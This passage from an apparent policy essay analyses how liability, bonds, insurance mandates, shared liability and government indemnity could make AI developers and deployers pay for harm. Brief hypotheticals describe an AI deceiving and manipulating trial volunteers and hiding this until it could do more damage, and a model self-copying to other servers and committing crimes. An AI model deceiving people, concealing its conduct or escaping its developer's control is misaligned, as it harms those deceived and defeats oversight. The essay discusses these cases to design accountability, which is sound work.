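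Debt can have the same effect. Suppose the developer has $600,000, enough to make testing worthwhile under either rule. It borrows $300,000, pledges its assets as security and pays the cash to its shareholders. A secured lender collects before accident victims do, so an injured patient can now collect only $300,000. Testing now saves the developer $12,000 a year under strict liability or $18,000 under negligence, less than it costs, so the developer stops testing under both rules. Under strict liability, the owners gain $14,000 a year, leaving out ordinary interest, and the harm that patients suffer without compensation rises from $8,000 a year to $42,000.

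Courts can reverse some payouts to shareholders that leave a company unable to pay its debts, but this will be much harder if the company made the payouts years before anyone was hurt.

Firms can also sell a liability to a poorer buyer. The owner of an American oil well must plug it at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells tended to pass to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

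Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, because small firms with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production, but that does not explain why firms left wells unplugged after production ended. An AI company could do something similar by selling an ageing product, along with its remaining users, to a firm with almost no money.

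### Evidence from drillers and factories

The best evidence that firms behave differently when they cannot pay for the harm they cause comes from Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond that pays for damage if the firm does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers based the price of each bond on the firm's finances and safety record.

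*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of similar firms in the same month, some with bonds and some without.

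The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms that left the industry fell from about 0.08 to about 0.025 for every lease they operated.

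Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by about 69%. The blowout figure is less certain because it compares the whole state before and after the law, as Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%.

The law worked partly by making firms more careful and partly by removing the worst ones from the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. That is a good outcome in the oil industry, where firms sell the same product. It would be less welcome among AI start-ups, because a new product may be lost when a small firm leaves the market.

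Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the opposite change, a ruling that made it easier for firms to avoid paying. American law makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility.

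The ruling changed the law for plants in some parts of the country and left it much the same in others. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent with each other, and did the same for plants that used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected areas released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than plants elsewhere. They also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

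The plants reported their own emissions, and most reported none into the ground, so the percentages are less exact than they look. Still, both the study and Boomhower's found that firms took more care when someone who could pay was liable for the harm.

### Who in AI cannot pay

Small deployers most resemble the Texas drillers, 80% of which had revenue below about $1 million a year. A start-up that builds a booking or prescribing agent on someone else's model may be no larger, yet its agent can cause harm costing many times what the company owns. Larger customers may ask the start-up for proof that it can pay, but third-party victims have no chance to ask.

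Victims can find it hard to collect damages from developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download, even if those developers are rich. Weil thinks such a developer could plausibly be liable even for a model that someone else has modified, but warns that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country. In the calculation above, y is then the developer's wealth in that country, so a company worth billions with $100,000 there has the same incentives as a firm worth $100,000.

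The largest developers can pay for ordinary accidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

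The company's cash would cover a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, but only if nobody else had a claim on it. If the company failed, its suppliers would also have claims. If those came to $200 billion, a quarter of its computing commitments, and the cash were divided in proportion to claims, victims and suppliers would get about 40 cents on the dollar.

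OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on equipment and buildings (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). The lack of debt helps victims, because no lender would collect before them, but the company has few physical assets for a court to seize. A company losing money at this rate might be able to pay for harm when it releases a model but not by the end of a trial.

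No AI lab could pay for more than a small fraction of the harm from the very worst accidents. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash is 0.8% of that, so if a model could help cause a similar disaster, the company would have a financial reason to take a precaution only if it prevented expected harm worth more than 122 times its cost. Its owners would also lose the value of the business, which strengthens the incentive but still leaves it far too weak to reflect the full harm.

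### Minimum assets and bonds

The most direct remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before they engage in risky activities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this excludes some firms that should take part. In Shavell's 1986 example, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but the risk is so low that the expected loss is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that could easily afford $100,000 and might have been careful anyway.

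The minimum does not need to match the worst possible loss, however. Requiring $1,000,000 of the clinic's developer would exclude a firm with $600,000, which already tests under either rule. A minimum just above $500,000 would ensure testing and let that firm in, but patients would still collect only about half their losses.

A bond improves on a simple asset test because the firm cannot quietly pay the money out to shareholders or pledge it to a lender. The US government has required gas producers on public land to post bonds since the 1920s, according to The Hamilton Project (2023).

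Governments often set bonds too low. A company can now cover all its federal wells in one state with a $500,000 bond, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), although the government can demand more from risky operators. At the plugging costs given above, that would plug between 3 and 25 wells. The University of Michigan's Ford School says state requirements are also often too low to get wells plugged. In Texas, bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021).

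The bonds in Texas changed behaviour a great deal without covering the whole loss, so a partial bond can still improve care. For an AI agent that prescribes drugs, a regulator could set a useful bond based on the cost of a typical injury. No bond of a practical size would affect a lab's decisions about a possible pandemic. Regulators could also require firms to buy liability insurance, but its effect on care depends on what insurers can observe.

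### Parents and financiers

Another approach is to make a richer party pay, such as a parent company. Akey and Appel's results suggest that parent companies would respond to being liable. The usual objection is that limited liability encourages investment, because shareholders who risk only their stake do not have to watch everything the company does. This is a good reason to protect someone with a few shares in a pension fund, but a much weaker reason to protect a parent that appoints its subsidiary's directors and approves its budget, because the parent already watches the subsidiary.

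If a parent company is liable only when it has run the risky operation itself, as after *Bestfoods*, it can avoid liability by leaving the operation to a subsidiary. Basing liability on the power to control the subsidiary removes that incentive. This test would still miss many of the investors behind AI companies, who own large minority stakes without formal control.

Lenders are a harder case. Suppose the law let accident victims collect before secured lenders, and the developer from the earlier example still borrowed $300,000 and paid it out. The lender would lose its money in any accident, so it would charge an extra $18,000 a year in interest if the developer did not test and $6,000 if it did. Testing would save the developer $12,000 in interest and $12,000 in its own expected losses. That is more than the $20,000 cost of testing, so the developer would test.

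This works only if the lender can tell whether the tests happened. If it can't, it charges the same interest either way, and the developer saves only $12,000 by testing. The economist Rohan Pitchford argued in 1995 that lender liability can even reduce care, because higher interest leaves the borrower with less to lose. A bank could require an independent audit of the model, but it would need someone able to judge the audit. A cloud company that finances a lab is better placed to judge it than a bank.

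### Making rival labs share the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one of the leading AI companies causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the others should pay the rest. A formula would set each firm's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on American state guaranty funds, through which other insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

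Suppose there are five labs with $100 billion each, and one of them could cause $400 billion of harm. If it does, it pays $100 billion and the victims bear the other $300 billion. Under a scheme that makes the other four labs cover the shortfall, they pay $75 billion each and the victims recover everything. The risky lab loses $100 billion either way, so the scheme gives it no stronger incentive to be careful, and any gain in safety has to come from the other four.

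The risky lab's four rivals do have a reason to act. For example, an audit that costs $150 million and lowers the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% would save the risky lab $100 million in expected losses, so the lab would not pay for it. The audit would save each rival $75 million, so no rival would pay for it alone, but the four together would save $300 million. To share the cost they would need an agreement, and agreements between rivals can break competition law. Friedman therefore suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the statute.

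The scheme could create moral hazard, since a lab might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the lab that caused the harm has run out of money. The lab then has no more protection than it has today, when victims bear the excess. Labs that may have to pay also have more reason to watch a rival they suspect of becoming reckless, which victims cannot do. Friedman concedes that bankrupting a lab might be unwise if it were about to make an important safety discovery, and suggests that in such cases the others could pay earlier, in the form of loans.

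The formula is a bigger weakness because it bases each lab's share on computing power and revenue, which measure how large a lab is, not how careful it is. A lab would owe the same share whether it doubled its safety spending or cut its safety team. A formula that included audited safety practices would be better, but someone would have to audit those practices.

The scheme also assumes that the other labs will be able to pay when victims file claims. An AI catastrophe might lead investors to abandon the whole industry, so the fund could have the least money when victims need it most. Shared liability raises the limit on what victims can collect, but five labs with $100 billion each could still pay only about 3% of the cost of another pandemic.

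### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes making it pay for dangerous decisions before one happens. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If an AI system did modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the company would pay for both the harm and the larger risk it had created.

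Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with serious side effects. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some fall ill. A court can value their injuries, and the company can pay for them. But the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage.

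The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1.6 billion. If the release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, an award of $16 billion per near miss makes the lab's expected liability equal to that loss. A large lab could pay that award. If the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $1.6 trillion, which no lab could pay.

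Weil acknowledges that the proposal works only if warnings are much more common than catastrophes. A system clever enough to wait for its opportunity might give no warning.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would fall from $16 billion to $1.6 billion. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better estimates. Even a poor estimate could help, since an award half the right size would leave the lab facing half of the expected loss instead of less than 1%.

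American constitutional law is a more serious obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If compensation for the volunteers' injuries were $20 million, a punitive award of $16 billion would be 800 times as much. A statute that explained how to calculate the award might persuade judges to allow a higher ratio, but Congress cannot override a constitutional limit.

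### Safety rules before anyone is hurt

If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider a backstop in which a regulator approves models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Such rules avoid the judgment-proof problem if the penalty is refusal of approval. A fine has the same weakness as damages, because a firm with $200,000 cannot pay a $1,000,000 fine either. A developer that must show its test results before selling anything has to spend the $20,000 or stay out of the market, however little it owns.

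The main objection is that regulators may require the wrong things. They know less than the labs about how models fail, and a rule written for this year's models may miss the dangers of next year's. Requiring the developer to show by any convincing method that the risk is low would become outdated more slowly than a fixed list of tests, but the regulator would need more expertise to judge whether the method was convincing.

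Safety rules have not made liability unnecessary in other industries. Federal rules already governed how the factories that Akey and Appel studied produced, managed and disposed of hazardous waste, but the factories still polluted more once their parent companies faced less liability. Like negligence, rules also leave patients to bear the remaining $20,000 a year of harm, so clinics use the assistant too much.

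## Requiring or encouraging insurance

A developer with $200,000 has little to lose from a lawsuit, but its insurer may lose far more. Regulators can therefore require risky firms to buy liability insurance. The insurer pays the injured patients, so it has a reason to find out whether the developer tests its model and to charge more if it doesn't. The danger is moral hazard, meaning that a developer may take less care once an insurer bears the loss.

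### What the insurer can check

Suppose the clinic chain and the nurse are careful, the developer is strictly liable, and an insurer covers the full $1,000,000 for a premium equal to the claims it expects. If the insurer can verify testing, it charges $20,000 a year with tests and $60,000 without them. The tests cost $20,000 and cut the premium by $40,000, so the developer runs them. If the insurer cannot verify testing, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer skips the tests to save $20,000. The insurer expects this and charges $60,000.

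| Developer's assets | Insurance | Does it test? | Yearly cost to society | Injured patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | None | Yes | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $1,000,000 | Full cover, testing verified | Yes | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $1,000,000 | Full cover, testing not verified | No | $80,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | None | No | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | Full cover, testing verified | Yes | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
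| $200,000 | Full cover, testing not verified | No | $80,000 | $1,000,000 |

Insurance leads the poorer developer to test its system if the insurer checks that it has done so. Without that check, insurance leads the richer developer not to test, although it does ensure that the poorer developer's patients are paid in full.

The poorer developer will not buy either kind of cover voluntarily. Uninsured, it expects to lose only $12,000 a year (6% of $200,000), while testing and verified cover together cost $40,000. The richer developer would refuse unverified cover, because it costs $60,000, more than the $40,000 it costs to test and pay its own claims. A legal mandate is therefore most useful for poor firms whose precautions an insurer can check, and it can do harm if it forces rich firms to buy cover from insurers who cannot check.

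Insurers often leave part of the loss with the customer, as a deductible. Even if the insurer cannot verify testing, a deductible above $500,000 would make the developer test, because testing cuts the chance of paying it by 4 percentage points. But a developer with $200,000 could not pay that much, so this remedy works only for firms that already had enough to lose.

Insurance also depends on liability. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), commenters writing on their own behalf criticised the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. In the clinic example, if the rule is negligence and patients can never prove that the developer skipped its tests, the insurer never pays for harm from untested models, so it has no reason to ask about testing.

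### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations in the American Midwest provide a good test of whether premiums change behaviour. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana from 1990 to 2003. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. All three states set up funds that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank, whatever the tank's condition.

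The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money in the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one asked $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
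|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were getting stricter. But the rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounted to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, that saved about $400 million.

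This estimate assumes that without the change Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and insurance would account for a smaller but still large drop of 0.94, or about 2,000 leaks.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, and most of the rest came from closures. The sites Michigan closed leaked more, though it did not close a larger share of its sites than its neighbours did. Owners acted because of the premiums. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks cut a station's premiums by about $3,300 in the first year, more than the roughly $2,700 the owner would have saved by putting off the work for a year. A flat fee would not have fallen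 when the tanks were replaced, so waiting would have been cheaper.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely. State inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day.

Every site in the study was insured, so the study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance that isn't. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), does compare insurance with other policies. It found that insurance can lead to efficient prevention where fines fail because small firms go bankrupt and escape them.

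A fuel tank is easy to insure well because its age, material and walls predict leaks, and an inspector can see all three. Some AI precautions are similarly easy to check. An insurer can find out whether a clinic's AI assistant keeps logs, whether it can renew certain drugs without a nurse's approval, and whether the clinic limits which records the assistant can change. It is much harder to judge how well a developer has trained and tested a model, so premiums will probably work better on deployers than on developers.

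### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have tools besides price, but they don't always use them. Trout (2025) tries to explain why in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could gain from an insurance mandate. Trout finished the research before joining the company, which did not fund it.

Trout reasons that insurance can improve on a firm's own incentives only if something has already distorted them. The standard case is a firm that could never pay for the harm it causes. Competition can also distort incentives, because a lab that funds safety research bears the whole cost while its rivals can copy the results. Insurers that cover most of an industry capture more of the benefit of such research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles.

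People also tend to ignore very unlikely disasters, especially at young companies that have never experienced one. Trout adds that the lab most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Managers who stay only a few years have little reason to prevent a disaster that might happen in twenty, and the prospect of a government bailout further weakens the incentive to prevent it. An insurance premium turns the risk of a distant loss into a cost in this year's budget.

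These distortions matter less when the victims are customers, who can refuse to buy an unsafe product. Trout therefore sees the most room for insurers in rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and injure strangers, such as a model under test that copies itself to other servers and commits crimes.

Whether insurers use that room depends on several conditions:

- **Few, large customers.** An insurer can afford to inspect a firm that buys $500 million of cover, but not a thousand firms that buy $500,000 each.
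- **Losses too big to learn from.** With small risks, insurers often sell limited cover cheaply and wait for claims to show them the right price. They cannot do this if one claim could ruin them, so they have to study the risk in advance or refuse to cover it.
- **Harm that appears soon and has a clear cause.** Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behaviour.
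- **A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual.** The policyholders own a mutual, so they keep the savings when accidents fall and have a reason to watch one another.
- **Little competition between insurers.** If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the next year.
- **Clear and strict liability.** An insurer can also cut its losses by hiring lawyers who keep damaging evidence out of court. Strict liability leaves less for them to argue about.

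Less competition among insurers can also do harm under a negligence rule. Courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with its industry, so a single insurer covering the whole industry could gain by keeping standards low. Trout's preferred market, with one specialist insurer, therefore depends on strict liability more than a competitive market does.

The fuel-tank study fits some of these conditions badly. Trout cites it as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but the average clean-up cost $125,000, and competing insurers sold policies to thousands of small stations. Insurance worked there because insurers could assess the risk at little cost. For small AI deployers, whether insurers can do the same may matter more than the size of the possible disaster.

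### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and it has disappointed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would spread good security practices by giving discounts to firms that followed them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this did not happen. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, but most set prices by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security paid much the same premium as before.

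Schwarcz and Wolff blame poor data, because firms hide many incidents and attackers keep changing their methods. They also argue that thorough inspections cost too much for insurers competing to win business. An insurer can learn from a questionnaire that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but not that someone forgot to switch it on for old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess. They want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of harm now, even though regulators will make mistakes too.

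Trout (2026) replied to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post that the Institute for Law & AI republished. Trout accepts much of the history but says cyber insurers have started to learn. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication. AI insurers can also attack a model to see how it fails, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

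Trout's second answer is that crude prices still discourage risky activity. Suppose the clinic's insurer cannot verify testing and charges $6 for each of 10,000 renewals. Like the developer's fee per renewal under manufacturer residual liability, this premium makes a clinic pay more if it renews more prescriptions. The developer has no more reason to test than before, but the clinic now pays for the risk of harm from each renewal. Such pricing would usefully restrain a lab that wants to release a model as widely as possible, but this is a much weaker claim than that insurers will make models safer.

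The two sides also read the same figures differently. In 2017 cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims, although the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion in insured losses that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price large risks well overall. Losses then jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and if it began in 2019, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. In any case, accurate prices for the industry as a whole keep insurers solvent without giving any single policyholder a reason to improve.

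Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument about developers for now, because they rely on what insurers did, while Trout relies on what insurers might do. But insurance and regulation can work together. If regulators required labs to report incidents and submit to audits, insurers would have the information they need to charge careless labs more.

### What firms could buy in 2026

Many insurers are refusing to cover AI. By April 2026, American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and probably cover it by default, but firms could lose that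 cover when they renew.

A few specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for the clinic chain but too little for a large hospital group that uses one model everywhere.

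The leading AI labs cannot buy nearly enough insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of coverage. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. Insurers also worry that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, because thousands of their customers depend on the same few models.

CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, since many businesses will not hire a supplier without insurance. The effect on safety will depend on the firm's wealth. A rich clinic chain that loses its cover has more reason to monitor the assistant, because it now bears the loss itself. A start-up with $200,000 has no more reason than before, and an injured patient can collect only that $200,000.

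### A narrow mandate

A law that requires insurance can fail if no insurer will sell the coverage, because it then effectively bans the activity. Trout compares two ways of writing such a law.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small ones | Named catastrophes only |
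| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a firm's own subsidiary | Only financially strong, independent insurers |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst harms, wait for claims data on the rest and spread their attention over too many customers. The largest companies would insure themselves through "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive moves money within one company, so it gives nobody outside a reason to inspect the model.

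The narrow mandate would concentrate the risk. Insurers told Trout they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Trout doubts anyone would offer much more than $500 million. The labs would therefore have to form a mutual, with the government ready to force insurers into a joint pool if they refused. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost a lab $200 million a year, less than half a percent of the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

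A $2 billion policy is small compared with what a leading lab already stands to lose. It would cover the first $2 billion of a loss, which a lab with $131 billion could pay itself, so it would not solve the problem of firms that cannot pay. Any safety benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections. A lab would have a strong reason to pass them if doing so cut its premium from $200 million to $100 million. But if the insurer could not tell safe labs from unsafe ones, the mandate would only add to labs' costs.

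For small deployers, a broad mandate looks better than Trout suggests, provided insurers can check their precautions. Cover of about $1 million was enough to change the behaviour of Michigan's petrol stations. The main drawback, which Geistfeld describes, is that injured people often pay twice for overlapping cover, so lawmakers should start with products that can badly injure strangers.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

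In the 1950s private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents on the scale that power companies wanted, and the companies would not build reactors without protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to break the deadlock. The present system has four parts.

1. **One party's cover pays.** The insurance of the company licensed to run the plant also covers its suppliers and contractors. A victim does not have to work out whose valve failed. After a very serious accident, the company must also give up defences such as having taken due care, so its liability is close to strict. This arrangement is known as channelling, and many other countries go further and let victims sue only the plant.
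2. **The cover is compulsory.** Each large plant must have $500 million of private insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint pool of insurance companies, supplies it.
3. **The industry shares larger losses.** If claims exceed $500 million, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to more than $15 billion.
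4. **Liability stops there.** Beyond that total the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims.

The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so nobody has yet had to use the shared layer of coverage.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurers deserve some of the credit, but federal regulators and the industry's own inspectors were also working on safety, and the record doesn't show how much of the decline was due to each.

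Channelling would suit only some AI harms. Trout would make developers exclusively liable for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt third parties. That is sensible if a model breaks out of its developer's own test environment, because the developer is then in the same position as the company running the plant. It would be a mistake in the clinic example, where nobody would monitor or review if only the developer had to pay. Channelling also fails when a developer publishes its model's weights, because thousands of strangers may then be running the model.

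Compulsory insurance is easy to enforce for nuclear reactors because nobody can run one without a licence. A similar rule for AI would need a list of the companies it applied to and a penalty for training or releasing a model without insurance.

Five labs could match the nuclear total by promising about $3 billion each. The nuclear scheme resembles Friedman's proposal for making rivals pay, except that each reactor's share is a fixed sum. For AI labs, it would fail in the same way if investors abandoned the whole industry after a catastrophe. Nuclear companies face less of this risk because households keep paying for electricity after an accident.

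The cap on liability is the part least worth copying. If a lab with $131 billion caused $400 billion of harm, the cap would limit its loss to about $15 billion, almost 90% less than it could otherwise lose. Trout thinks a high cap does little damage because firms stop taking more precautions once their liability passes a certain level. That may be true of a utility choosing a pump, but a lab deciding whether to release a model that might cause a disaster should have as much at stake as possible.

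### Government indemnity

Under the original Price-Anderson Act, private insurers offered $60 million in coverage for each plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more in taxpayer money. As the number of reactors grew, Congress replaced most of that promise with the industry's shared layer of coverage.

Governments already insure the worst disasters in practice, since they can hardly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Companies that expect this have less reason to be careful. Trout argues for formal indemnity, a government promise to pay claims above a certain level, because the government can then demand something in return, such as a fee or private insurance for the first layer of losses. After the September 11, 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects stalled because banks would not lend without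 that coverage. Insurers offered it again once the government agreed to share the losses.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the nuclear system. It also recommends that the government build a database of AI incidents, which would help private insurers set prices and would cost far less than the backstop.

Setting the fee is the hardest part. The nuclear and terrorism programmes charged roughly flat rates, so a careful firm paid as much as a careless one, and the federal flood insurance programme has long struggled with its prices. A fee based on risk would address the problem of firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe, because they would pay the fee every year, before any catastrophe happens. A lab with the same yearly risk as in the punitive damages example would pay $1.6 billion a year, which a large lab could afford, and would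 save $800 million a year by halving the risk.

No one can measure such a risk directly, so the government would have to rely on judgment. It could survey experts, including the labs' own staff, and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, this method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honest answers the most profitable. The labs would still have an interest in a low estimate, and one that was ten times too low would leave taxpayers carrying 90% of the risk for free.

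### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, already sell catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A lab would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The lab would pay the investors interest each year. If a disaster defined in the bonds' terms happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage. Because this money would be set aside from the start, payments to victims would not depend on the lab being solvent.

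The contract has to define what counts as a disaster. It can pay after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It can pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but the event may turn out to be harmless. It can also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but spreads the cost of one lab's carelessness across all labs.

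AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because nobody knows the true risk, would demand interest of 10% to 14%. A lab would therefore pay five to seven dollars for every dollar it expected the bonds to pay out. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide roughly $350 million to $500 million in total. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

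To encourage safety, the interest rate would depend on an independent score of each lab's precautions. This would have little effect at the starting size. If each lab had $100 million of bonds and a bad score added four percentage points to the rate, a careless lab would pay an extra $4 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions on safety.

The bonds' price might still be useful as a public estimate of the danger. AI Frontiers suggests that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than labs or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares, so they would lose money on the bonds just as their other investments were falling. Bonds on Florida hurricanes don't have this problem.

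## Untraced harm, higher penalties and criminal exposure

Insurance and bonds provide money for victims who win in court, but many victims never sue. A patient who falls ill after the clinic's AI assistant renews the wrong drug may blame age or bad luck, and may never learn that software approved the prescription. The developer then pays nothing, even if it is rich and well insured.

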